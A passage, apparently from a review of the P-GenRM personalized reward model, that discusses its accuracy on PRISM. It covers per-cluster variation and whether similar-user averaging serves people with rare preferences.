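| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, averaging 16 own and 8 similar-user markings | 75.9% | 68.1% |

VPL and GPO were again less accurate than a model with no personal information, this time for real users. The comparison may be a little unfair to them, because the plain model trained on the unfiltered data. Even so, nothing here suggests that they did poorly in simulations because the users were simulated. The gain from personalization on PRISM was also modest, at 2 points before averaging.

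The model's accuracy ranged from 58% to 75% across the clusters, which had 18 to 930 PRISM samples each, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Chance could produce all of this variation even if the model were equally accurate in every cluster, because a typical cluster has 105 samples, which gives a standard error of nearly 5 points.

A 70-billion-parameter pooled model was right on 63.4% of samples, but its macro accuracy was 60.6%. The two figures were almost the same for *P-GenRM*'s personalized model. This suggests that the pooled model was less accurate on small clusters and that personalization removed most of that difference.

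This may not be good news for people with rare preferences, because the clusters come from the model's own descriptions of what users wanted. If the model misses someone's unusual taste, that person ends up in a large cluster, and the cluster's average hides the error. The model also writes a new description for each situation, so one person's samples can fall into several clusters. A small cluster may therefore contain a common taste on a rare topic rather than a rare taste.

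Averaging over similar users may also work less well for people with rare tastes. When the model used only eight similar users and none of the person's own choices, its accuracy on PRISM fell to 57.7%. Using 16 similar users alongside 16 markings from the person's own choices gave 64.6%, compared with 66.7% for the person's own choices alone. Similar users are evidently an imperfect substitute for the person's own choices, and people with rare tastes have fewer similar users. If seven of the 720 PRISM users in this test shared a taste, each would have only six like-minded users, so at least two of the eight "similar" users would want something else.
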